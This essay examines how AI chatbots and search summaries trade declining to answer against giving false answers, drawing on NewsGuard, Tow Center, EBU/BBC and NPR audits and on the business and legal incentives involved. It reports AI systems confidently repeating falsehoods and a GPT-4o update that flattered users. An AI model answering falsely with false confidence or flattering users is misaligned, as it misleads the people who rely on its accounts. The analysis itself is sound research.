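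NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, while false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) give figures for June and July 2025. The table counts a debunking as a right answer, and its last three columns are calculated from the first three.

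| Round | Right | False | No answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 69% | 26% | 33 |
| June 2025 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 88% | 32% | 32 |
| July 2025 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 95% | 21% | 55 |
| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 100% | 35% | 30 |

Between the two Augusts, the chatbots gained 14 right answers per 100 prompts and 17 false ones. Whether they improved depends on the penalty for an error. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns zero, the later chatbots score higher only if the penalty is below about 0.8 points. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges that its broader fail rate fell from 49% to 35% over the same year, so it is accurate to say both that false claims roughly doubled and that failures fell.

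NewsGuard calls the change a structural trade-off in which chatbots with web search stopped declining to answer and began repeating what they found. That explanation looks incomplete given the summer figures. From June to July, non-answers and false claims both fell. From July to August, false claims rose by 15 points, although non-answers could fall by only 5 more points. Each round uses new claims, and differences in their difficulty probably explain much of this movement.

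Perplexity, an answer engine built around web search, is an even clearer exception. The Decoder reports that it debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% of them a year later. It had no non-answers in 2024, so greater willingness to answer can't explain its errors. If the average weights the ten chatbots equally, Perplexity accounts for more than a quarter of the rise in false claims. The 46.67% figure is imprecise, however, because it represents 14 of 30 replies. Even if all 30 were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 66%.

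NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly rounds. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The public summary doesn't give the share of non-answers, so we can't tell from it whether chatbots have started declining again.

### Questions that have a findable answer

The Tow Center tested eight tools on questions that a conventional search engine could answer. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose excerpts for which Google listed the original among its first three results. They gave each excerpt to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Since the answer was always available, every non-answer was a missed chance to answer correctly, though still better than naming the wrong article.

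ChatGPT identified 134 of 200 articles incorrectly, signaled doubt in only 15 replies and never declined. Its coverage was therefore 100% and its selective risk at least 67%. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. Blocked access doesn't explain why it declined the most, because none of the publishers blocked its crawler, the program that collects pages for it. The paid tools answered more questions correctly than their free versions but also made more errors, because they declined less.

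Two of the test's coding categories can overlap. A reply counted as "completely incorrect" if all three graded details were wrong or missing, and as "not provided" if it contained no information, so a long reply that never names an article could fit either description. The researchers also ran each query only once and warn that a second run would probably give different results.

The EBU and BBC study shows how much refusal rates depend on the choice of questions. Most of its questions, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, came from real searches by news audiences. The study recorded only 17 refusals in 3,113 questions across four assistants, including Copilot. Even if all 17 came from Copilot, it declined only about 2% of its questions, a few months after declining most of the Tow Center's excerpts.

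The EBU reports that refusals fell from 3% in an earlier BBC study to 0.5%, and takes this as a sign that assistants had become more willing to answer. But the two rounds used different questions, and the first used mostly paid versions while the second used free ones. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers also lifted those blocks during the tests, which gave the assistants more evidence than usual, so the refusal rate for ordinary users may have been higher.

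One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when a simple "we don't know" would have been accurate. But the EBU toolkit that accompanies the study lists both refusing legitimate news questions and an over-confident tone as faults. An assistant can meet both demands only by getting better at choosing which questions to decline, because moving its threshold for answering reduces one fault while increasing the other.

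### When the search page shows no AI answer

A search engine can abstain without saying so, by showing its usual links with no AI summary above them. An evaluator can easily count these abstentions by entering each query and recording whether a summary appears.

Google says it limits when it shows its search summaries, called AI Overviews. In May 2024, after the summaries had given absurd advice such as putting glue on pizza, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that the company aimed not to show them for hard news, where accuracy and freshness matter. She also described new limits on queries for which they had not been helpful. Her statement is direct evidence that a company can set a stricter rule for one category of question.

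The EBU's researchers considered testing AI Overviews in 2025 but found that Google often didn't show them for current news, including most of the study's main questions. That seems to have changed by July 2026. NPR ran 30 queries about false stories from recent months, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and AI Overviews appeared for 27. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half, and DuckDuckGo, which lets users adjust how often summaries appear, was in between.

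The EBU and NPR used different questions, so we can't tell how large the change was from their results. The results show that Google was by then producing summaries for many questions that sound like hard news. It may have relaxed the rule, or its system may not have classified these questions as news.

NPR also compared the summaries with the links below them. It counted the links as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false story. The summaries failed more often than the links, while chatbots failed less often. Withholding more summaries might therefore have left these users better off, but the comparison is rough, because a page of links passes if it has one sound, relevant result, which the user may never open. Google disputed the method, saying many of the failed responses gave useful context and the queries were rare.

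After NPR sent its failed queries to Microsoft, those queries stopped producing summaries. Microsoft could evidently withhold answers to particular questions, but this doesn't show that it changed its general threshold for answering. An outsider who reports failures to a company should withhold some of the test questions, or the next round of testing will measure how well the company fixed the failures it was told about.

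### Several explanations for the same fall

Declining became rarer in the NewsGuard and BBC comparisons, and at least three changes could have caused this. Web search gave chatbots answers they had previously lacked. Companies relaxed rules about sensitive topics. They may also have lowered the confidence threshold for answering.

Refusals were common in 2024. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* examined 300 responses to 100 questions about that year's British election and found that Gemini often refrained from answering, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered. NewsGuard also reports that in the earlier non-responses, some chatbots cited the end date of their training data and others avoided sensitive subjects. Some of the 31% non-response rate therefore probably came from refusals, and the fall to zero can't be attributed entirely to a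 change in how chatbots handle uncertainty.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers updated their chatbots to decline fewer prompts and gave them web access during the same period. Both changes made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts.

Better search and a lower threshold both raise coverage, but selective risk should stay the same or fall with better search and rise with a lower threshold. NewsGuard's figures fit a lower threshold, since selective risk rose from 26% to 35%. The BBC's figures fit better search, since the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% as refusals fell. But neither organization held the questions fixed, and a harder set would also raise selective risk. The operators know which change they made, but they keep their thresholds secret.

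### The argument that abstaining loses customers

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, made the commercial case against abstention in a 2025 article in *The Conversation* responding to the preprint by Kalai and colleagues. Xing argued that if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to 30% of questions, users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave. Xing had seen something similar in an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with those that showed confident readings, even when those readings turned out to be wrong.

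Xing also argues that estimating uncertainty is expensive across millions of queries a day, because the system has to consider several possible answers or do other extra work. That is worth paying for in chip design or medicine, where an error can cost far more than the computation. Most consumer services earn too little from each question, so in Xing's view their operators have little reason to reduce hallucinations this way.

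The 30% figure is the weakest part of the argument. It depends on ordinary use consisting largely of questions about obscure facts, but people also ask chatbots to edit letters and explain recipes. Chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's prompts in August 2024, yet by early 2025 OpenAI was reporting 400 million weekly ChatGPT users to the Tow Center. Users tolerated non-answers on some topics, though few of them would have asked questions like NewsGuard's.

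The cost argument applies to some methods more than others. Asking a model the same question ten times is expensive, but the model already computes the probabilities of an answer's words when it generates the answer, and a small classifier that uses the model's internal states adds little expense. A model can also learn to abstain during training, as GPT-5-mini did, without a separate estimate of uncertainty. The main expense may be the labeled questions and repeated testing needed to keep a threshold accurate, but an operator with many users can spread that expense across them.

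None of these audits or statements provides a public record of a company lowering its threshold for answering to keep users, which would settle the question of motive. OpenAI has said publicly that it ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but this doesn't help because that ranking is compatible with almost any threshold.

The closest evidence about internal decisions concerns flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users far too readily, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but it released the update anyway because trials with users looked positive. User approval can thus outweigh a warning about quality. It could also count against a version that abstains more, since users notice a non-answer at once but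 may never discover that an answer was false.

### How people judge doubt

Experiments support part of this account. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but," people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. A company that judged the hedges only by users' trust would therefore have rejected them, even though they improved users' accuracy. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but," had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

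Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by public vote. Users see replies from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. Stefan Pasch (2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Replies that declined for ethical reasons won much less often than ordinary replies, and also less often than replies that declined because of a technical limitation. The larger penalty was therefore for ethical refusals, and it doesn't measure the penalty for an honest "I don't know." Still, a voter who doesn't know the right answer has little reason to prefer an abstention to a plausible falsehood. The reward models tested by Fein and colleagues, which gave lower scores to hedged answers, could have learned that preference from people like this.

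Most users also rarely check answers. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. BBC research cited by the EBU found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. If few people discover errors, an operator that tracks only how often users return will underestimate the harm from wrong answers and set its threshold too low, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

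These studies all measure immediate reactions. None follows people for months to see whether they leave a service that declines too often, or one that has misled them.

### Reasons for a company to abstain more

Professional customers may want a stricter threshold than the public does. A law firm that has to check every citation gains little from an invented one, and Xing accepts that abstention can be worthwhile where errors are expensive. An operator can set different thresholds for the two markets, so making a professional product more cautious doesn't require changing the free one. Paying customers may not already get more caution, though, because the paid tools the Tow Center tested declined less often than the free ones.

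Public rankings of hallucination rates give developers another reason to make their systems abstain, at least on the tests used for the rankings. Press scrutiny can also have a quick effect, as Microsoft's response to NPR showed, but the effect may be limited to the queries that journalists tried.

Companies can be held legally liable for some of the false answers their chatbots give. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because its website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The total was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but the same error could recur with every customer who asks. It is cheaper for such a company to have its chatbot refer customers to the written policy than to give a doubtful answer.

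The law doesn't always favor abstention, however. In 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia dismissed a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and on the fact that the journalist had not believed the story. An operator could conclude that a standing warning provides much of the legal protection it wants, even if its system never declines to answer.
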